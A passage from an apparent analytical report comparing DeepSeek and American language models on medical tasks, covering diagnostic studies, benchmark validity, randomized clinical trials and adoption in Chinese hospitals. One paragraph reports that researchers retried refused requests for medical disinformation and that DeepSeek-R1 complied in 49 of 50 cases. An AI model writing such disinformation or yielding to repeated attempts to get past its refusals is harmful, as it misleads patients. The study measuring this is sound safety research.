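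Zhang and colleagues don't break the count down by tier, so it isn't clear whether the 24 best studies also found DeepSeek better, though someone could check using the extracted data they published. A high tier wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a study that carefully follows new patients can still compare an old model with a new one.

*Publication bias*, where researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others, could also distort the count. In early 2025 a free Chinese model that beat ChatGPT was news, and a doctor who found it slightly worse may not have bothered to write that up. DeepSeek's losses would equal its 126 wins if another 53 losses had gone unpublished. That would be 42% of all its losses, which is a lot, but these studies are cheap to run and easy to abandon. The bias could also favor ChatGPT if journals preferred warnings about a model that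 hospitals were adopting quickly.

### Fifty patients from ten hospitals

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used private patient records, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Ten Chinese hospitals each submitted 20 records of inpatients from January 2025. The researchers drew 50 of these at random, with quotas for 14 specialties. They translated the records into English with DeepL, and two reviewers checked every translation.

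In the main test, each model read patients' admission notes, without the doctors' diagnoses, and had to diagnose each patient. The researchers dropped three ambiguous notes, leaving 47. Two specialists in the relevant field marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the answers to plain text so that the layout wouldn't reveal which model wrote them. The specialists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90.

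R1 gave a fully correct diagnosis in 30 cases (64%). A model that the researchers call GPT-4o-reasoning, which they ran through Microsoft's Copilot, also got 30 right. OpenAI has no model of that name, so it isn't clear which one Copilot was using. V3 got 28 right. GPT-4o got 25 right through ChatGPT and 21 through Copilot.

The seven systems tested did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), but that doesn't show they are equally good. With 47 cases, one model would have to lead another by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant, if we treat their results as independent. R1 led GPT-4o in ChatGPT by 11 points.

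The models also answered 12 questions about each of the 50 discharge summaries, for example how to group the patient's medicines or whether the record contained an error. Copilot's reasoning model got 555 of the 600 questions right, R1 got 545, and GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 485. Both reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, even after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that R1's advantage over GPT-4o came mainly from reasoning before it answered, which some American models of the time also did.

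The study measures whether a model agrees with specialists who read the same admission note, not whether it reaches the final diagnosis. One answer lost a point for calling a benign ovarian tumour a teratoma because the note didn't contain enough evidence for that, and it would have lost the point even if surgery had later confirmed a teratoma. About half of the partly correct answers were incomplete, such as one that listed acute heart failure but left out the patient's high blood pressure. Completely wrong answers were rare but could be dangerous, as when a model mistook a miscarriage for an ectopic pregnancy.

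### One patient with sarcoma

*A comparative study on DeepSeek and ChatGPT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 and GPT-4o on bone and soft tissue tumours. R1 led by 19 points on 249 exam questions. In a test closer to clinical work, both models analysed a written case of Ewing's sarcoma, a rare cancer that usually starts in bone. Nine senior clinicians scored the analyses from 0 to 10 on seven aspects, without knowing which model had written each one.

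| Aspect | R1 | GPT-4o | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 8.56 | 7.78 | 0.051 |
| Pathology | 7.67 | 8.00 | 0.332 |
| Imaging | 7.11 | 6.00 | 0.002 |
| Laboratory findings | 7.22 | 6.67 | 0.147 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 8.11 | 7.78 | 0.345 |
| Treatment | 7.89 | 7.44 | 0.176 |
| Coordination between specialties | 7.56 | 7.89 | 0.305 |
| Total (out of 70) | 54.11 | 51.56 | 0.022 |

The models differed significantly on only one of the seven aspects, and GPT-4o scored higher on two. Imaging accounts for 1.11 points of the 2.55-point difference in total score, although both models were given a written description rather than a scan.

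The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. With seven independent tests of equally good models and a significance threshold of 0.05, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The researchers set a corrected threshold of 0.005 for their exam results. The imaging score would meet it, but the total score would not.

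A more basic problem, which no correction can fix, is that all nine clinicians read the same two texts about the same patient. Their scores can show that R1 wrote the better analysis of this case, but adding more clinicians wouldn't show which model would do better with another patient. *Assessing the Accuracy of Diagnostic Capabilities of Large Language Models* has a milder version of this problem. It found that DeepSeek scored significantly higher than ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on four of five criteria, but it used only six cases.

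The tumour researchers also seem to have misunderstood the models. They say R1 has 280 billion parameters, when it has 671 billion, and attribute its lead to parts specialised in medicine, although DeepSeek built it as a general model. They left out OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, saying it was still a preview with limited access, but OpenAI had released the full version in December 2024, two months before the test.

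### Twelve questions about hives

In *Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked R1 and GPT-4o 12 questions in Chinese about urticaria (hives). A panel of 29 dermatologists and 38 other people rated the answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. R1's average score was higher on all 12 questions. If the models were equally good, one of them would score higher on all 12 in only about 1 in 2,000 such studies, so the panel clearly preferred R1's answers.

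The dermatologists gave R1 the top mark for accuracy 76% of the time and GPT-4o 63%. The researchers found that GPT-4o contradicted clinical guidelines in three answers, while R1 made no obvious mistakes. In one answer, GPT-4o said that omalizumab, a drug for chronic hives, acts against interleukin-5, but it blocks the antibody IgE. A specific error like this is better evidence than an average rating because any reader can check it.

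It is hard to tell how much of R1's lead in the ratings was due to better medical content. R1's answers averaged about 520 words and GPT-4o's about 860, and R1's were shorter on 11 of the 12 questions. The researchers acknowledge that length may have influenced the raters. The paper compares the models on eight ratings for each question, making 96 comparisons. Thirteen were statistically significant, all in R1's favour, though about five would be expected by chance. Nine of the 13 concerned simplicity and none concerned accuracy.

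They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage in Chinese, and that having one team write both the questions and the answer standards was risky. The paper's table lists 17 of the dermatologists as aged 18 to 25, so many were presumably still in training.

### Split results in *Nature Medicine*

Tordjman, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with a more evenly matched model, o1, in *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks*. Like R1, o1 reasons before answering, and it came out only a month earlier.

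| Task | R1 | o1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licensing questions (accuracy) | 92% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (accuracy) | 57% | 55% | 0.76 |
| Cases from the Médicilline database (accuracy) | 74% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Classifying tumours by standard criteria (accuracy) | 74% | 81% | 0.10 |
| Quality of diagnostic reasoning (rating) | 3.61 | 3.22 | 0.005 |
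| Summaries of imaging reports (rating out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.8 | <0.001 |

R1 explained its diagnoses better than o1, but its diagnoses were no more accurate, and o1 wrote better summaries. Given these results, a hospital that wants help with radiology reports and one that wants to teach students could reasonably choose different models.

A second study in the journal used 125 patient cases, according to Institut für Medical Data Science's *Nature Medicine Publikation* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 and R1 did as well as GPT-4o and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, and sometimes better.

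### What raters reward

Ratings depend on what researchers ask raters to judge, because long answers have an advantage on completeness and short ones on simplicity.

Comparisons between models and doctors show how much completeness can matter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities*, showed 600 relatives of intensive-care patients written answers to 30 common questions. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers satisfied 67% of the relatives, while an experienced clinician's satisfied 43%. In separate ratings, DeepSeek also scored higher for completeness, clarity and empathy, but did not differ significantly in accuracy or safety. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in advice for patients who had left hospital. Blinded physicians rated the AI answers 16% higher than doctors' answers for completeness and 7.5% higher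 for accuracy. One chatbot could likewise outscore another by being more thorough, even if it were no safer.

The ranking can also depend on the scale used. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, DeepSeek scored 32.0, ChatGPT 31.5 and Claude 25.6 on a checklist for the quality of health information. Such checklists usually give credit for naming sources, and Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek always gave references, but in their worst answers ChatGPT invented half of them and DeepSeek 58%. Claude would probably have come first if the models had been ranked by how few references they invented.

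Local documentation conventions also affect these comparisons. In a single-centre study, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, DeepSeek wrote better ward-round records for poisoning patients than ChatGPT or the physicians did. The researchers list its fit with Chinese documentation conventions among its strengths. That fit is useful in a Chinese hospital, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at toxicology.

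Blinding may also be weaker than it sounds, because a doctor who uses DeepSeek every day may recognise its style even without the name. Researchers could test this by asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer, but none of the three detailed studies above reports doing so.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) avoids several of these problems. Its 620 questions came from real queries, and physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing the source. However, the study included no Chinese model, and the questions came from users of OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors that was one of the four tools tested.

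### Old models in new papers

The studies of inpatient records, sarcoma and hives all tested their models within the same six weeks in early 2025. The studies were published 9 to 20 months later.

| Subject | Models | Tested | Published | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hives | R1, GPT-4o | 9 February 2025 | 27 November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 |
| Bone and soft tissue tumours | R1, GPT-4o | 3–4 February 2025 | 9 January 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 |
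| Inpatient records | V3, R1, GPT-4o, o3-mini | 27 February – 12 March 2025 | 13 November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, GPT-6 Astra |

The delay does less harm if both models are equally old, because the comparison is still fair, though dated. A mismatch between generations is worse, and it can favour either side. In the first two studies it favoured R1, which is a reasoning model, over GPT-4o, which is not. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, it favoured the American model. Experts rated ChatGPT-5.5 Instant above DeepSeek-V3 for accuracy, by 4.37 to 4.12, but V3 was more than a year older. Similarly, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of open-ended questions correctly and R1 81%, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro ten months after R1.

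*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real cases from a Croatian hospital, and two blinded oncologists from other hospitals graded the treatment advice. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 out of 5 and DeepSeek scored 4.18. In the second 50, the gap shrank to 4.46 against 4.20 and was no longer significant. The researchers call the DeepSeek model "Deepseek-v3-r1", which isn't one of the company's product names. The size they give, 671 billion parameters, fits both V3 and R1, so readers can't tell exactly how old the DeepSeek model was.

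Newer models don't always do better than older ones. In *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, physicians rated R1 above Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 80 questions about high-altitude medicine. Tencent's HY 2.0, also newer than R1, came last of the four. *Performance stability despite iteration* found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.2 did not significantly improve on R1 and GPT-4o on the 2024 Chinese licensing exam. Readers therefore can't correct for a model's age by adding a few points to its score.

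Chat apps make versions harder to track because a company can change the model behind the same name. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, for example, so "R1" in a paper may refer to either of two models unless the paper gives a date. Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by recording the full version and running every model through the same programming interface. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) does both for 32 models from 12 developers, with identical prompts.

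### Studies with newer models

Several studies from 2026 compare Chinese and American models that were released closer together. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* reports a blinded test on 100 cases. *Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis* covers information for the public. In *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, experts rated answers about guidelines for eye surgery. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* tested the same software with four models. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, by Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), models questioned 150 simulated primary-care patients in Polish and then diagnosed them.

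| Subject and measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory medicine section (composite rating) | DeepSeek-V3.2 20.9 | GPT-5.2 22.7, Gemini 3 Pro 21.4 |
| Scoliosis (rating out of 6) | DeepSeek-V3.2 4.86 | Claude Opus 4.6 5.53, ChatGPT Thinking 5.4 4.84 |
| Eye surgery guidelines (expert rating) | DeepSeek-V4 4.89 | GPT-5.5 Instant 4.96 |
| Advice after discharge (composite rating) | Doubao-1.8 4.78, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.74, Qwen-Max 4.62 | GPT-5 4.93 |
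| Primary care (correct main diagnosis) | Kimi K3 78.7% | Claude Opus 5 74.0%, GPT-5.6 70.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7% |

An American model scored highest in all four of the newer studies that include DeepSeek, whereas DeepSeek won more often than it lost in 2025. One possible reason is that the earlier studies often compared R1, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which is not one, while DeepSeek's rivals now are usually reasoning models too. But four studies are too few to establish a trend, and the difference in scores on eye surgery was not significant (p = 0.13). The eye surgery answers differed more clearly in readability. By a standard formula, a reader would need about 16 years of schooling to follow GPT-5.5's answers and 19 to follow DeepSeek's, so neither would suit most patients.

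In the scoliosis study, Claude did much better than ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which were practically level, so the models' country of origin explains little of the result. In the laboratory medicine test, the three models scored almost the same on multiple-choice questions (96%, 95% and 94%), but raters of the free-text answers put GPT-5.2 clearly ahead of the other two.

The Polish study tested the newest models and had the best result for a Chinese one. Kimi K3 led the general-purpose models on diagnosis, while Claude Opus 5 led on choosing tests and initial treatment. The company that ran the study makes Doctorina, a competing medical product that came first on diagnosis with 82.0%. The company had less reason to favour one outside model over another than to favour its own product.

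Kimi led Claude by 4.7 points, or seven cases, which could easily be chance. The margin of error was 7 or 8 points in the comparisons between Doctorina and the general models. Kimi's 12-point lead over Gemini is probably real.

Nkansah and colleagues also ran Doctorina twice on the same patients. Of the 143 cases in which both runs produced a valid diagnosis, 17 were right in one run and wrong in the other. Many clinical studies ask a model each question only once, and with a dozen questions, variation of that size could change which model scores higher.

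## Whether test scores predict performance with patients

In the clinical studies comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT, no patient's treatment depended on the models' answers. A correct answer helps a patient only if someone has given the model the right facts and then acts on its reply. Few studies of any model follow patients through these steps.

### From a score to a benefit

Suppose a woman is suddenly breathless because of a blood clot in her lung, and her calf has been swollen for two days. A model can help her only if several things go right.

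| Step | In this case | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | It links a swollen calf and breathlessness to a clot | Exam questions, such as the CNMLE and MedQA |
| It gives the answer under real conditions | It suggests a clot from hurried, incomplete notes | HealthBench, simulated consultations, tests on hospital records |
| The user supplies the right facts | She mentions her calf | Experiments in which people question a model themselves |
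| The user acts on the reply | Her doctor orders a scan | Studies of decisions made with and without a model |
| The patient does better | She gets treatment in time | Trials that follow patients |

A small lead in medical knowledge can shrink before it affects treatment. Suppose that, given the key facts, one model answers correctly for 92 patients in 100 and another for 90. If users supply those facts 80% of the time and act on the reply in 60% of those cases, the difference falls from two patients in 100 to about one (2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96). The effect on treatment would be smaller still, because some of those patients would have received the right treatment anyway.

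A model can also make up for a weakness in a later step. For example, if a patient forgets to mention her swollen calf, the model can ask about leg swelling. Baichuan trained M3 to ask such questions, so M3 could help patients more than its exam scores suggest, but only a study with real patients could show whether it does.

### What a correlation of 0.59 means

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) measured how well benchmark scores predict results in clinical studies. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies that each tested at least three models. They then compared how the models ranked on each clinical task with how they ranked on 15 benchmarks, using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

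MedQA, the set of American licensing questions, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.59. But GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, reached 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, reached 0.52. Much of MedQA's correlation therefore seems to reflect a model's general ability.

Kim and Yoon describe the clinical results as "real-world", but 66% of the evaluations used multiple-choice questions and the rest used human ratings. Most of the material came from written cases, quizzes and board exams. The 0.59 correlation therefore mostly shows how well one test predicts another, and the correlation with patients' health could be much lower. MedQA predicted results on diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge fairly well, but it was less accurate at predicting results on communication with patients, overall management and extracting information from records.

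The paper also reports *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52, which means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs, if there were no ties.

Those pairs include very unequal models, such as GPT-4 and a small Llama, so the odds are worse for two models with similar scores. Suppose MedQA scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.59, a model that leads by 20 points would do better on the clinical task about 85% of the time, and a model that leads by 2 points would do better about 54% of the time. The scores of today's best models are closer together, so a 2-point lead is larger relative to the spread, but correlations also tend to be weaker within a narrow range.

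The figure may not apply to current Chinese models. Kim and Yoon's search ended on 10 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek released R1, and more than half of the evaluations were of GPT models. They also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. In their data, models with extra medical training did not do substantially better than general models of similar size.

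### Exams and practice

The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* compared 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. The best models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests closer to practice. Safety scores were 40–50%. The review concludes that exam scores are a misleading measure of readiness for the clinic, and that models shouldn't yet work without human oversight.

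The gap is probably real, but its size means little because the percentages measure different things. Scores on tests of clinical practice range from 46% on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult diagnoses, to 70% on MedAgentBench, which uses a simulated record system. The 60% on HealthBench is a share of rubric points, so it doesn't mean that a model fails 40% of patients.

Testing a model on the same kind of case in two formats gives better evidence. The review cites research in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the model read a complete written case and 62.7% when it had to get the facts through conversation. Both formats require much the same medical knowledge, so most of the 19-point drop must come from collecting and using the facts.

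The review's figures come from old models. Its HealthBench result matches that of o3, from April 2025. Newer American and Chinese models have scored higher on HealthBench, and GPT-6 Astra is about 18 points ahead of GPT-5 on HealthBench Professional, according to figures Ant published. The 45–69% range therefore no longer describes what the best models can do.

Safety is harder to update because a single score covers very different risks. DeepSeek-R1 and Copilot's reasoning model tied for first place at diagnosing Chinese inpatients, but they differed when Yang and colleagues asked them to write convincing medical disinformation, such as a claim that smoking is healthy. If a model refused, the researchers tried up to three times to get around the refusal. R1 complied in 49 of 50 cases and Copilot's model in 35, though Microsoft's own filters may explain some of Copilot's refusals.

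### When people use the models

A randomized trial led by the University of Oxford tested whether members of the public could get the right answer from a model capable of giving it. Doctors helped to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time (Reuters, 2026).

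The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through the scenarios with one of the models or with whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. People with a model identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. These participants often left out important facts, but the models also gave misleading replies. Two people described the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in slightly different words. One received advice to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

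The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may ask more questions. Still, the 60-point drop from the model alone to the model with a user is far larger than any exam gap between leading Chinese and American models.

Teaching people how to use a chatbot can help. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but half first watched short videos on how to start, steer and end the conversation. Raters who read the transcripts scored the video group's awareness of their own health needs at 2.95 on average, against 2.34 for the others. The gain was smaller in rural areas (0.53) than in towns (0.73).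 The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

Access to a capable model doesn't always help doctors either. The review of 39 benchmarks cites randomized research in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians.

A study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on who judges. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after getting feedback from a model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Many comparisons of DeepSeek with ChatGPT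 also rely on specialists who judge only written text.

### Trials in Chinese hospitals

The largest randomized hospital trial of a chatbot in China used an American model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model, listed in the paper as "GPT-4.0 mini". The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals, in Guilin and Gansu. A third of the patients used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third went straight to the doctor.

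| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes (both PreA groups) | 0.07 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Help with coordinating care, rated by doctors (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Even counting the time the doctor spent reading, PreA saved the doctor about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot beforehand, probably in the waiting room. Help from staff made no significant difference, so a hospital might not need to pay for it. Doctors in the trial also saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues who weren't in it (28.5 against 24.8).

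The ratings are weaker evidence than the times. Patients knew whether they had used PreA. Without PreA, doctors received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so it isn't surprising that they found PreA's report more useful.

Tao and colleagues did not measure whether patients recovered faster or had fewer missed diagnoses. They compared the doctors' notes and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between patients who had used PreA and those who hadn't. They take this as a sign that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The result also gives little reason to expect PreA to affect patients' health, except through how doctors use the time they save.

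Before the trial, the team tried training PreA further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. This lowered experts' rating of its diagnoses on simulated patients from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. The consultations were short, and the model learned to skip questions and tests as the doctors had.

The evidence for Chinese models is thinner. In their review of 353 articles on DeepSeek, Zhang and colleagues noted a lack of randomized trials with outcomes that matter to patients. Later research has come closer to clinical practice. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether DeepSeek could help junior doctors in Guangzhou diagnose critically ill patients on admission. The study used the records of 200 patients whose treatment was already over, so the model couldn't have affected their outcomes.

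Another trial at a Chinese hospital randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis to a chatbot called OPBot or to traditional health education (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026, *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*). The trial's main aim was to find out whether such a programme is feasible. It began in February 2024, almost a year before R1 came out, and did not compare OPBot with another model.

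### The trial in Kenya

Chen Xiuyuan, a Beijing surgeon, told Yicai that a recent *Nature Medicine* study from Uganda found no improvement in patients' outcomes when a model worked fully automatically. Chen was probably thinking of a trial from neighbouring Kenya, in which the model did not work automatically.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The staff were clinical officers, who train for three years and treat most patients without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. While an officer typed notes, the tool checked them in the background and raised an alert if something looked wrong. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Officers could ignore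 the alerts and made every decision themselves.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result if officers with the tool saw more patients at clinics where failures are common. The confidence interval means the data are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a slight harm.

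An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025). Several of the study's researchers worked for OpenAI. In the later trial, experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool, but these improvements did not produce a clear difference in patients' health.

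One reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. With a failure rate of 2%, even a perfect tool could help only one patient in 50 by this measure. Officers also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's choice justified only 28% of the time.

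Clinicians could not safely follow every alert, however, because the experts judged 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Another study in African primary care, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians in that study left their notes unchanged 62% of the time.

The Kenyan trial supports Chen's remark that it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result is due to the model or to its users, since a better model would have made little difference to the officers who ignored its advice. The trial doesn't support Chen's point about fully automatic models, because a person stood between the model and every patient.

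### A trial that would compare the models

No published trial appears to have compared a Chinese model with an American one on patients' outcomes. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Urology Medical Education* is a randomized trial that includes both, but it concerns teaching. Several of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial also tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and two Google models on 507 written cases from Kenya in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026). Physicians rated the answers. The trial in Kenyan clinics used only GPT-4o, so it did not test whether the other models' answers help patients.

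A direct comparison could use a tool like AI Consult in the outpatient departments of several Chinese hospitals. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool. For each patient of a doctor who has it, software would randomly choose LingSante-3.1-flash or GPT-6 Astra to check the notes. Both models would receive the same instructions, Chinese guidelines and length limit, and their alerts would look identical. The researchers would use the same version of each model throughout the trial.

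Unlike the Kenyan design, this one lets each doctor work with both models, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. This is possible because both groups have a tool and the doctor can't tell which model is behind it. Agweyu and colleagues had to randomize officers instead of patients, because an officer who learns something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. The doctors without the tool would show whether either model is better than none.

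The main outcome could be death, an emergency admission or a serious missed diagnosis within 30 days, judged by doctors who don't know which model the patient's doctor had. For the usual standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome.

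| Bad outcomes with each model | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.8% | about 73,000 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 20% and 17% | about 2,600 |

The second row is close to the benefit that Agweyu and colleagues estimated for AI Consult, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Their trial had fewer than half the patients needed to detect a benefit of that size reliably, even before allowing for differences between officers. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, they estimate that detecting a modest effect may take more than 100,000 patients. The difference between two good models is probably smaller than the difference between using a good model and using none, so a head-to-head trial in ordinary primary care could need even more patients.

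A trial would be more practical if it enrolled patients at higher risk, such as older people with heart or lung disease who come in with new symptoms. If a fifth of them had a bad outcome, a few thousand patients per group could be enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. The trial could still miss a smaller difference, so the researchers should state in advance how large a difference would matter to a hospital. They should also record the doctors' time, unnecessary tests and harmful advice that doctors followed, because two models with equal patient outcomes could differ on all three.

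The trial would have to be quick. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. If researchers kept the notes and outcomes, with patients' consent, they could later run newer models on the same cases and see whether they flagged patients the old ones had missed.

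## Use in Chinese hospitals and health apps

Chinese hospitals adopted language models long before any trial had shown which one helps patients most. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced its DeepSeek installation on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out. A month later, 33 of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals had installed DeepSeek. The first study of its performance in health care appeared on 28 February, so these hospitals had almost no published medical evidence to rely on.

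*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 DeepSeek installations in 48 of the 100 hospitals it covers, based on the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts up to 28 June 2025. The hospitals said that 35 of these installations would help with diagnosis, 29 with writing records, 28 with appointments and 23 with treatment or medicines.

Hospitals mentioned testing the model before 21 of the 58 installations. They gave results for 13 and never explained how they obtained them. They reported diagnostic accuracy of 90–100%, while published studies of DeepSeek found 62–92.5%. The hospitals may have tested narrower tasks, such as recognising a single disease, or picked their best results. They may also have run tests that they didn't publish.

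The review counts announcements, and Jiang and colleagues point out that an installed model isn't necessarily in full use. Chen Xiuyuan, the Beijing chest surgeon, told Yicai in November 2026 that hospitals mostly use language models to question patients before a visit and to write records. He is only one observer, but the uses he describes are much more modest than those hospitals planned in 2025.

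### What the models do in hospitals

Online clinics, like the hospitals in the PreA trial, use chatbots to question patients before the doctor does. Xinhua's 杨 (2026) reports in *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* that an "AI doctor" called Dawei at JD Health takes patients' histories and answers routine questions at any hour. Future Doctor, another online provider, uses a model to take every patient's first history. The company then sends patients with common illnesses to its own staff doctors, harder cases to hospital specialists and the most serious ones to a team of experts.

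To produce medical records, software transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, and a model rewrites the transcript in the hospital's format for the doctor to correct and sign. West China Hospital in Chengdu told China Daily that its system wrote more than 1.1 million records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours (*Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals*, 2026). That is about 16 minutes per record, which is plausible for a long discharge summary but not for a four- or five-minute outpatient visit, so the estimate depends on which records the hospital counted.

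Leading hospitals have also built assistants for single specialties. In Peking University First Hospital's assistant for chronic kidney disease, fixed rules flag dangerous test values and block unsuitable prescriptions, while a language model imitates a discussion between kidney, blood pressure and diabetes specialists. The rules still work if the model gives bad advice, so the system's safety depends only partly on how well the model performs.

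At Beijing Tiantan Hospital, a system called Xiaojun Doctor 2.0 drafts reports on head CT scans in under a minute. The hospital puts the system's diagnostic accuracy at nearly 80%, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition article *哪些“AI医生”已上岗？* (2026). At that accuracy, a radiologist has to check every draft, and the hospital says this is how it works.

The next table shows how far some of these systems have spread. The figures come from the hospitals and companies themselves, and in Med-Go's case partly from local government.

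| System | Purpose | Reported reach | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Go (East Hospital, Shanghai) | Suggestions during consultations | 46 community health centres and over 30 large hospitals | Installations |
| Xiaojun Doctor 2.0 (Tiantan) | Draft reports on head CT scans | Over 40 institutions | Installations |
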